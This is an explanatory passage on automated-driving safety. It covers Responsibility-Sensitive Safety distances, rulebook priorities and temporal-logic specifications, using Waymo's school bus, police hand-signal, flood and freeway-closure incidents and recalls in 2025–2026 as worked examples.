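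The team tested this in a driving simulator, with a car in front that braked hard to a stop. The adaptive version succeeded in all 54 runs. A version with its limits fixed for a clear, dry day succeeded in 81.5 per cent of runs overall and in half of those on snow. In most of its failures, the gap was long enough, but the car braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. Tyres share their grip between braking and steering, which the adaptive version takes into account and the one-lane formula does not.

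The simulator made the task easier than a real road would. It had three surfaces, and the team matched the three friction values to them. The model had also trained on pictures from the same simulator, which raised the share of test pictures where it got all four labels right from 42.5 to 98.3 per cent. None of the labels is "ice", which on a real road can look much like water. A wrong label recreates the earlier problem of the 79 m gap in the rain.

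### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

The value of b_max depends partly on measurements of cars and partly on a decision about which dangers a driver may ignore. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say so, and they want regulators to set such values. A high b_max protects people in the following car if the car ahead makes a rare, violent stop, but it causes longer queues for everyone else on the road.

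Lawyers and standards bodies call behaviour "reasonably foreseeable" if a careful designer has to allow for it. The *Overview of P2846* (2022) from IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, gives the example of a driver approaching a pedestrian. The pedestrian could leap sideways into the road at any moment, but drivers go by experience and do not plan for that. IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving published the standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022.

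For an initial set of scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model has to consider. For example, a model of following distance needs to assume some limit on the front car's braking. The standard is technology-neutral, so a maker can apply it to RSS or to a rival model.

The standard does not set values for these assumptions. Two makers could both follow it while one assumes the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and the other allows for 9 m/s². With the other figures unchanged, the first maker's cars would keep a distance of 60 m and the second's 85 m. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), describes ways to choose values for a given scenario and validate them. It is guidance, so makers choose the values until a regulator does. The working group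 has since completed an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025.

Fitting the parameters to recorded human driving still leaves a choice about which values to use. Yang and colleagues cite several studies that tried it, and conclude that values matching the average driver may be too risky in bad weather and too cautious in good weather. A more basic problem is that if people habitually drive too close, a model fitted to their behaviour will too.

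### Road users the car misreads or cannot see

The formula treats measured speeds and distances as true. If the front car is doing 28 m/s but the sensors report 30, the car behind keeps 79 m when the safe distance is 86 m. Designers can add a margin for errors of known size. Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, start from a model of a controller that assumes perfect sensing, add a stated measurement error, and work out how much error is tolerable.

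A safety margin does not help if the sensors miss an object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to use three sensing subsystems built on different technologies and have the car follow the majority. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, the probability that at least two miss it is at most 3cp², where c measures how far their errors coincide and equals 1 if they are independent. Counting false alarms doubles the bound to 6cp². If p is one in 100,000 per hour and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion. A manufacturer could then test each subsystem for roughly 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion.

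The entire saving depends on c. If one subsystem always fails when another does, c is 100,000 and the extra subsystems gain nothing. The researchers argue that radar works in weather that blinds cameras, and that in heavy snow a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to report objects that are not there. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of c.

Testers can also judge perception by its consequences. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of RSS that takes perceptual uncertainty into account. Under this version, a perception error counts as a failure if it permits an action that accurate perception would rule out. Overestimating the speed of the car in front would therefore be a failure, unlike misjudging the colour of a parked van.

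The scheme handles pedestrians in plain view fairly well. With the paper's example figures, a car must always be able to stop at least half a metre from someone standing in a residential street. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that people will stay on the pavement. A car must still brake if someone enters the road a safe distance ahead, so the rule would have required Uber's car to brake for Herzberg in Tempe.

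Hidden pedestrians are harder to handle. If the car had to assume that any hidden spot might contain someone moving at any speed, it could hardly drive in a town. RSS therefore limits what the car must expect to emerge from hidden spots, and lets it assume that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not dart out in front of it.

That assumption involves a trade-off between speed and safety. With the response time and braking used earlier, a car needs about 15 m to stop from 30 km/h and 35 m from 50 km/h. If a child steps out 20 m ahead, the slower car can stop in time but the faster one cannot. The formula cannot determine whether cars should slow to 30 km/h beside every row of parked vehicles, so somebody has to decide. Koopman and colleagues would base the decision on context. A child in the road is unlikely in the middle of the night and very likely just after a ball has rolled out.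 People also drive this way, but the protection then depends on how accurately the car estimates the odds.

### Gaps in dense traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers commonly leave much less than 45 m at 30 m/s. If each car is 5 m long, a lane at that speed carries 2,160 cars an hour with 45 m gaps, about 1,280 with 79 m gaps, and about 870 with 119 m gaps. Other drivers would also move into gaps as large as the last two, and the RSS car would have to drop back each time.

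*Vision Zero* (2019) argues that RSS could prevent almost all car accidents without reducing the flow of traffic. It proposes building the model into ordinary driver-assistance systems, which would act before an emergency develops, without a general reduction in speed. The calculated gaps support the claim about traffic flow if b_min is close to b_max. With both set to 8 m/s², the 19 m gap would let a lane carry more traffic than it does today. But that setting relies on good tyres and dry tarmac, and passengers would sometimes experience full braking.

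Hasuo points to work that also shortens the gap by allowing the car to swerve as well as brake. But a swerve requires free space in the next lane, and there is little of it in dense traffic. The problem also arises in air traffic. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which uses the RSS distance to space out air taxis, cautions that the rule guarantees nothing about traffic flow.

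### Blame and harm

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. Hasuo sees this rule as an answer to the uncertainty about the limits of their liability that deters companies from selling automated cars, although courts may assign responsibility differently.

Suppose a child runs out and the front car brakes at 9 m/s², a little harder than the assumed maximum, b_max, of 8 m/s². The follower is 79 m behind and brakes at 4 m/s², as its specification requires, so it hits the front car at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The proper response also forbids the front car to brake harder than b_max, so under RSS its driver is to blame for the collision, even though braking that hard saved the child.

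The rule about avoiding crashes softens this result. When another road user breaks the rules, the RSS car must take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else. Here the follower can probably brake harder, so it would have to. According to Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page, a car must even cross a lane line if necessary to avoid a crash.

The scheme does not always assign blame for a crash. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle too close for the follower to avoid. The follower is entitled to assume that the front car is keeping its own safe distance. The front car has broken the rules but is not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that responsibility is unclear in this case.

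Researchers also use RSS to measure safety by counting how often a car comes closer than d. These violations are easy to mistake for near-crashes. *ScenePilot* (2026) compares the RSS distance with a physical limit that assumes no reaction delay and the hardest possible braking. For two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes, that limit is zero, so a car that follows at 70 m when RSS requires 79 m has broken the rule but is far from crashing.

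An autonomous car can also be involved in a good deal of harm without being to blame. RSS would normally hold the driver behind responsible for rear-end collisions like those that repeatedly involved Uber's test cars. A regulator who counted only crashes that were the autonomous car's fault would miss most of these collisions and any injuries to the people inside. UN rules instead use a model of what a careful human driver could have avoided as their benchmark.

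## School buses and police hand signals: rules that conflict and rules that must be remembered, 2025–2026

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car can keep to the strictest limit that applies. Traffic law is harder to follow, because two rules can require opposite actions at the same moment, and some rules still apply after the person who gave the order is out of view. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had both problems in 2025 and 2026, first with school buses and then with police officers directing traffic by hand.

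When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers must stop, often including oncoming ones, because children may cross in front of the bus where drivers cannot see them. In Texas, drivers must wait until the bus moves off, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

### Cars that stopped and then drove on

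The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report about a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall for the software in 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation.

Waymo had designed its cars not to impede priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, past flashing lights and an extended stop arm.

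A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. The ADS then began to wrongly determine that it was in the way. The engineers had not changed the rule about priority vehicles, but they had changed the predictions it used as input. The faulty priority had done no harm until then. It resembled an insufficiency that has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, except that this trigger came from inside the software.

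The filing gives these dates:

- On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had folded in. Waymo later identified this as the first known case.
- In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause.
- On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed it on all the cars in stages.
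- On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, among other things, and decided on a recall.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. It said the sensors and collision avoidance kept working as the cars passed the buses. That is somewhat reassuring, but drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may come out from behind it too late for anyone to brake.

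The repair mainly changed the order of two rules, so the ADS no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not describe them.

### Ranking rules in a rulebook

Engineers at nuTonomy, another self-driving car company, had already developed a notation for such priorities. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines an outcome as everything that happens on the road over some period, including what other road users do. A *rule* gives each outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies fully and grows with the seriousness of the violation.

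The scheme forbids no outcome outright, because sometimes every available outcome breaks a rule and the car still has to choose one. Rule writers therefore have to consider how a rule should be broken. If a 45 km/h speed limit scored 1 whenever the car exceeded it and 0 otherwise, a car that had to speed for one second could keep speeding without worsening its score. Counting the seconds above the limit solves this. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still slows down as much as it can.

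A *rulebook* is a set of rules with some ranked above others. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher rule that x violates less. If every rule is ranked above or below every other, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie.

Two rules with invented scores are enough to reproduce Waymo's fault. The bus rule's score is the number of seconds a car spends driving past a school bus whose signals are on. The impeding rule's score is the number of seconds the car holds up a priority vehicle. Suppose the children need another 20 seconds to board, driving past the bus takes 4 seconds, and the ADS wrongly predicts that the waiting car is holding up the bus.

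| Plan | Bus rule | Impeding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 |
| Proceed | 4 | 0 |

If the bus rule ranks higher, the car waits, which matches the cars' behaviour after the repair. If the impeding rule ranks higher, the car proceeds, which matches their behaviour before it. The 4 seconds have no effect in the second case because the higher rule already determines the choice.

The author can also leave the two rules unranked, which is why the ordering is called *partial*. Waiting then does worse on one rule and proceeding does worse on the other. If no higher rule decides between them, the two plans are not comparable and the car's planning software may choose either. Censi and colleagues want this freedom. In their example, a car can pass an obstacle by staying in its lane or by crossing the lane boundary to leave more room. A rulebook that ranks neither lane keeping nor clearance above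 the other leaves the choice to the manufacturer. That is reasonable for a parked van, but a missing ranking, like a permissive ODD, can also allow unsafe behaviour. If the author forgets to rank the school bus rule, the car is allowed to drive on.

The ranking of the two rules would not have mattered if the car had predicted correctly. A car that waits for a stopped bus while children board does not hold the bus up, so waiting should have counted as breaking neither rule. It would then have beaten proceeding whichever rule ranked higher, or with no ranking at all. Waymo's repair therefore makes its cars tolerate one kind of false prediction.

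Designers could also weight the penalties and add them up instead of ranking the rules. Suppose each second of driving past the bus adds 10 points and each second of impeding traffic adds 1. A 20-second wait then scores 20 and a 4-second pass scores 40, so the car waits. But if a child in a wheelchair needs 60 seconds to board, waiting scores 60 and the car drives past. Under a strict ranking with the school bus rule on top, the car would wait however long boarding took. Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums only between rules of equal rank.

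Ranking rules strictly can also cause problems, so scoring each rule needs as much care as ordering them. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car. Because the bus rule ranks highest, no delay to the ambulance can justify driving past the bus. The car can still pull over, since the bus rule as written here counts only seconds spent passing the bus. If the rule counted any movement, the car would block the ambulance until the bus left.

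Rankings can also produce unattractive choices. In a test with nuTonomy's planning software, a car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The engineers had limited the car's braking so that it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting something. When collisions that would be its own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. Censi and colleagues say this ranking fully captures the model of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If so, a car following that model may also choose a faster collision to avoid being at fault.

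The software on nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, down to "do not scare farm animals". A company could write a base rulebook for everywhere and add local rules to it. But Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing preferences only if it is given the lowest priority. A school bus rule belongs near the top, so adding it can reverse choices that the engineers have already tested.

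They also think that regulators, not engineers, should set the important priorities after public debate, especially those concerning safety and liability. Waymo's ranking of school buses against priority vehicles was an engineering decision that became public only when it went wrong. Another became public in July 2026, when Waymo recalled software that was "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards over staying out of motorway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

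### The wrong answer from Michigan

The violations continued after the repair. By 20 November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Its lawyers complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the update was in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

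Those five do not prove that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence that it did. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Allowing for school holidays, that is still about one a week.

The recall may also have addressed only part of the problem. Waymo tied 12 citations to its faulty priority, fewer than the district had counted by then, and some of the district's videos show cars that did not stop at all. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that its cars had trouble recognising the signals, which changing the priority would not fix.

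A violation on 12 January 2026 shows how that can happen even when the car detects a possible problem. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin just before eight in the morning, in clear weather, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

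The car then contacted *remote assistance*, off-site staff who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path but do not steer it. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it did not explain in its preliminary account why the agent answered incorrectly.

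In rulebook terms, the answer removed the bus rule from the calculation. If there is no school bus with active signals, driving past it violates nothing. Add a third rule that counts seconds of delay, as any taxi needs, and the scores become:

| Plan | Bus rule | Impeding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Proceed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a car does not register a school bus's stop signal, it will proceed even if Waymo has ranked the school bus rule above all others. This may have happened in the Atlanta incident. Waymo said its car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

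Designers can improve how the car uses an agent's answer. Suppose that before asking, the car estimates a 90 per cent probability that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. A "No" multiplies the initial odds of 9 to 1 by 0.02/0.98, which reduces them to about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16 per cent. These figures are made up, but they show that even after a fairly reliable agent answers "No", there can still be about a one in six chance that children are getting on the bus, which is far too high for the car to drive past it.

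A car that treated the answer as evidence would stay put and ask a second agent. A second "No" would bring the probability below half a per cent if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same unclear picture. The car could require a second opinion only for answers that permit it to move, since a wrong "No" could kill someone, while a wrong "Yes" would cause a short delay.

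### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had improved its cars "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). By contrast, the safety researcher Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars were dramatically worse than human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis.

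Human drivers set a low standard. Austin's school district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses between August 2025 and NewsNation's report of Waymo's 19 violations. Waymo's share was about one in 350. Its cars were as bad as everyone else if they made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and ten times as bad if they made up one in 3,500. Waymo ought to know how many stopped buses its cars meet in Austin, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Peña giving a national figure, "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States". Readers can't check either comparison without the Austin figure, and most of the 19 violations came before the update Peña was describing.

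An average also does not show how often human drivers and Waymo's cars repeat a violation. Koopman reports that only 2 per cent of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. Waymo's cars share one software driver, so a fault in it recurs until somebody changes it. Koopman thinks a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when the school buses run, but Waymo refused. The request amounted to removing those hours from the ODD until the repair worked, which Waymo could have done without understanding the fault. Koopman suggests that regulators should impose such exclusions after repeated violations, similar to penalty points for drivers.

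Another car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. It noted that most of the incidents had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and somebody has to record a violation before a citation can be issued. Austin has cameras on all its buses, while Koopman says the reports from Atlanta depend on people happening to see the cars.

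Koopman also asks whether the fault was old or new. According to Waymo's filing, the behaviour in the recall began with the August release. Millions of earlier miles therefore provided little evidence of how the new software would respond to a school bus. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw this weakness in proving safety by distance driven.

### An officer hidden by traffic

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's filing for recall 26E087, which followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

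Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report that appears to describe the same crash, in Austin. One of the officers had directed the other vehicle, a passenger car, into the junction. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars were towed. Waymo marked the situation as within the system's ODD, meaning its cars were supposed to be able to handle it.

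Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall of 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems on 19 November.

The car lacked a rule that continues to apply during *occlusion*, when one object hides another from a sensor. A lorry hid the officer when the car moved off, so no ranking of rules would have prevented this crash, even one that put obeying the police first. The sensors were not at fault, since they could not see through the lorry. Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe, where it discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's classification changed.

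### Writing "until" as a formula

The rule "Stop when an officer tells you to" could mean that the car must be stopped whenever it can see the signal, or that it must stay stopped until somebody releases it. *Temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for time, can express either meaning exactly. Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to specify what programs must do as they run.

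Take three statements that can be true or false at each moment:

- h: the car sees an officer signalling it to stop.
- s: the car is stopped.
- r: the car sees an officer releasing it.

Two time symbols are enough here, G for "globally" and W for "weak until". The formula G s means that s is true at every moment. The formula s W r means that s stays true until r becomes true, or for ever if r never does. The arrow → means "if ... then", and ∧ means "and".

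The first reading, stopped whenever the signal is visible, is

G(h → s).

The second reading, stopped until released, is

G((h ∧ s) → (s W r)).

In words, whenever the car is stopped and sees the officer's signal, it stays stopped until it sees a release. (A complete specification also needs a rule for coming to a stop in the first place, since a moving car cannot be at rest the instant the officer's hand goes up.) The crash gives this record:

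| Moment | What happens | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car is stopped and sees the officer's signal | true | true | false |
| 2 | Crossing traffic hides the officer | false | true | false |
| 3 | The car moves off | false | false | false |
| 4 | The cars collide | false | false | false |

The first formula holds at all four moments in the table. At moment 1, the signal is visible and the car is stopped, as required. At the other three, h is false, and an "if ... then" statement with a false condition counts as true. The car therefore satisfies the formula even though it crashed in front of a police officer.

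The car's stop at moment 1 also counts under the second formula, but from then on s must stay true until r becomes true. At moment 3 the car is moving and has not been released, so the formula is false. A program checking for violations would have caught the error as the car began to move, before the collision.

The first formula would have failed even with better sensors. At moment 3 the car's sensors showed a clear junction and no officer, much as they would at a junction where no officer had ever stood. A rule based only on the present must therefore let the car go at both junctions or hold it at both. The second formula needs memory, but only enough for one switch. The software turns the switch on when the car stops for an officer, turns it off when an officer releases the car, and keeps the car stopped while the switch is on.

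In Jackson's terms, the requirement is that the car obeys an officer's order for as long as the order is in force. The first formula meets this requirement only if an order is in force exactly when the car can see the officer giving it. That assumption fails when a passing van blocks the car's view, because the order is still in force.

The school bus rule has the same form. If b means that the car detects a school bus with its signals on, and q means that the bus has switched them off or moved away, the rule is G((b ∧ s) → (s W q)). The cars in the December recall violated both this formula and the simpler G(b → s), because the lights were still flashing in front of them. Those cars needed a better ranking, whereas the car at the police junction needed a memory. Neither helps in the January case, because after the agent's "No" the car treats b as false, so both formulas are satisfied on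 the car's own record even though both are violated on the record of the bus's cameras.

Censi and colleagues note that a rulebook's author can define its rules in temporal logic. A formula by itself determines only whether a car has obeyed, so the author might score the hand-signal rule by the number of seconds the car moves before the officer releases it. The author might also rank this rule above the one about traffic lights, because an officer's signal overrides a green light.

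Most of the work of turning traffic law into formulas is deciding what the variables stand for. The release r is harder to define when there are several officers at the junction, as there were in May. A driver has to work out whether a wave is meant for them or for the next lane, and whether one officer can cancel another's order. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. The formula doesn't answer these questions, so the perception software that supplies the value of r has to. If that software mistakes a pedestrian hailing a taxi for a release, the car will drive off and still satisfy the formula.

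### An officer who leaves

Unlike the visible-signal formula, the until formula can leave the car stopped for ever. If the officer holds up a hand to stop the car, then gets a radio call and drives away without releasing it, the car satisfies s W r by staying at the junction.

Logicians also have a *strong until*, written s U r, which adds that r must eventually become true. This forbids waiting for ever, but the car cannot make an officer wave, so the formula makes the car responsible for something that depends on somebody else. Van Lamsweerde would call the officer's eventual signal an expectation of the police. Nobody can detect a violation while the car is still waiting, because the release might still come, however long the wait has been.

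A time limit, the obvious repair, would not rule out a repeat of the 8 May crash. Suppose the car may go if it has not seen the officer for 30 seconds. If a lorry gets stuck across the junction and blocks the car's view for 40 seconds, the car will move off after 30 without a release.

It is safer to make the car distinguish between not seeing the officer and seeing that the officer has gone. Let g mean that the car has had a clear view of the whole junction for 30 seconds and nobody there was directing traffic. With ∨ for "or", the rule becomes

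G((h ∧ s) → (s W (r ∨ g))).

The timer now stops when a lorry blocks the view. Once g is true, the car goes back to obeying the traffic lights. The perception software has to do more in this version, because it must keep track of what it cannot see. The 30-second limit is a compromise. An officer might stand at the kerb for longer than that, talking to another driver, and expect the traffic to stay stopped, but a longer limit would cause the car to block more junctions where the police have left.

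An incident in Phoenix on 20 November 2026, two weeks after Waymo had finished the update, shows that hand signals are not the only orders with this structure. A Waymo car had stopped at a crash scene while an officer strung police tape in front of it, from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol car. According to the company's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the tape came off the bumper and fell to the ground, and the car inched forward. The officer stepped in front and signalled it to stop, which it did. (The station itself describes the car as driving through the tape and getting stuck in the junction.)

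The update was about hand signals, and according to Waymo the car obeyed the officer's signal. But a human driver would have understood that the road was still closed after the tape fell. If engineers write a separate rule for how long each kind of order lasts, they will need one for tape, one for cones that have blown over, and one for a flagger who has turned to talk to a colleague. Under a general rule, a closure would stay in force until someone with the authority to lift it did so, and the car would then have to recognise closures and authority in forms that nobody had listed.

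In Phoenix, the officer called Waymo's support line, and the car backed up and left by another road. A car that has waited a long time without r or g could ask remote assistance whether the officer has gone. The agent would have the same camera view, obstructed by the same lorry. The agent could also be wrong, as in Austin, or too busy to answer, as during the San Francisco power cut of 2025.

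## Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes: setting the limits of Waymo's operation, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Another Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the same city about two weeks earlier, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026) reported.

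Waymo's filing describes the defect as slowing without stopping for a "potentially untraversable flooded lane" on faster roads. In Jackson's terms the specification was at fault, because it let the car drive into water that the car's sensors and perception software had already identified as a possible danger.

Slowing down for water on the road is often right, but it hardly helps when the water is deep enough to lift the car. Most water on roads is shallow, and the main danger is aquaplaning, in which a tyre rides up on a film of water and loses its grip. A slower car is much less likely to aquaplane, while a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. Waymo does not explain the car's choice in its filing, but since the defect affects only faster roads, the risk of being hit from behind may have influenced the software's choice.

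### When water becomes untraversable

A current pushes a car sideways, and the tyres resist with friction. Water also lifts the car, which leaves less weight on the tyres. The car starts to slide when

½ρCAv² > μ(m − ρV)g

where ρ is the density of water (1,000 kg/m³), C a drag coefficient of about 1, A the area of the car's side under water, v the speed of the current, μ the friction between tyres and road, m the car's mass, V the volume of water it displaces and g the acceleration of gravity.

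As an example, a 2,000 kg car has a flat underside of 8 m², 20 cm above the road, and sides 4.5 m long. We assume a friction coefficient of 0.5 and ignore the wheels and any water that leaks in.

| Depth of water | Weight left on the tyres | Current that moves the car |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1,200 kg | 5.1 m/s |
| 35 cm | 800 kg | 3.4 m/s |
| 40 cm | 400 kg | 2.1 m/s |
| 45 cm | none | any |

The model is crude, but it explains why nobody can define "untraversable" by depth alone. A car that only a very fast current could move will float if the water is fifteen centimetres deeper.

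A car cannot easily judge the danger of floodwater from a distance, because its cameras and lidar register the surface of the water, not the road beneath it. Light from a lidar 2 m above the road meets a puddle 50 m ahead at just over 2 degrees, so most of it bounces away from the car. If the car has an accurate map of the road's height, it can estimate the depth by finding the water's edge and working out how far the road dips below that level. This works for a still pool over an intact road. But according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), shallow-looking water can also hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast currents.

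Engineers could instead write a rule about what the car can measure. "Stop for any standing water" is easy to check, but it would halt the service in every heavy shower. "Stop unless a similar car has just crossed in the same lane" is less restrictive, but human drivers also get stranded by following others into floods.

Waymo has not said which rule it will use. Its Safety Board decided on 24 April to recall the software in 3,791 cars, and the company promised in its filing to provide a final remedy later. On 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to describe that remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have filed one by early December.

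### Keeping the cars away from floods

Until then, Waymo relies on a narrower ODD, which it applied to every car on the day of the San Antonio flood. This ODD excludes more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded higher-speed road. Waymo uses weather controls to limit when the cars may drive and map changes to limit where.

In Jackson's scheme, this leaves the specification S unchanged and adds an assumption to E that the car will not meet deep water on a fast road. This approach is quick because Waymo needed no new driving software and did not have to work out how to measure a flood. But somebody now has to make the assumption true, which depends on forecasts, warnings and knowledge of which roads flood.

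A storm in Atlanta tested the arrangement exactly a month later. A weather station there measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said an empty car had got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. Debris in the storm drains, which rain forecasts don't cover, had made the flooding worse.

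Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the city's newspaper, was riding in another Waymo car that afternoon. Her account in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes three different failures:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got itself out.
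- Under a bridge, cars in the left lane were getting through with ease. Hers took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck again.

The second failure differs from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed. If Knudsen is right about the speed, this car either did not detect the water or did not treat it as a hazard. The first failure shows a weakness in the fallback, because a car that leaves its ODD needs somewhere safe to stop, and a storm can flood that place too. The restriction in Waymo's filing applies to faster roads, so it would not have covered a car park even if the triggers had worked.

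The newspaper asked how a Waymo car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer. Weather controls cannot help in that case, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop.

Early warning is not enough if the response is too weak. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo tracked the weather and reduced its San Francisco fleet before a storm on 18 November. By the time Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m., one car was blocking a flooded junction and another had broken down elsewhere. Running fewer cars reduces the expected number of strandings, but the cars still on the road run the same software and face the same flooding.

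### Twenty-four entries into closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts. The company's filings and press reports of them give this record for 2026:

| Date | Place | Cars that entered closed lanes or construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
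| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | US freeways | 8 |
| 9 November | US freeways | 3 |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked off a lane, and Waymo stopped freeway trips again. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

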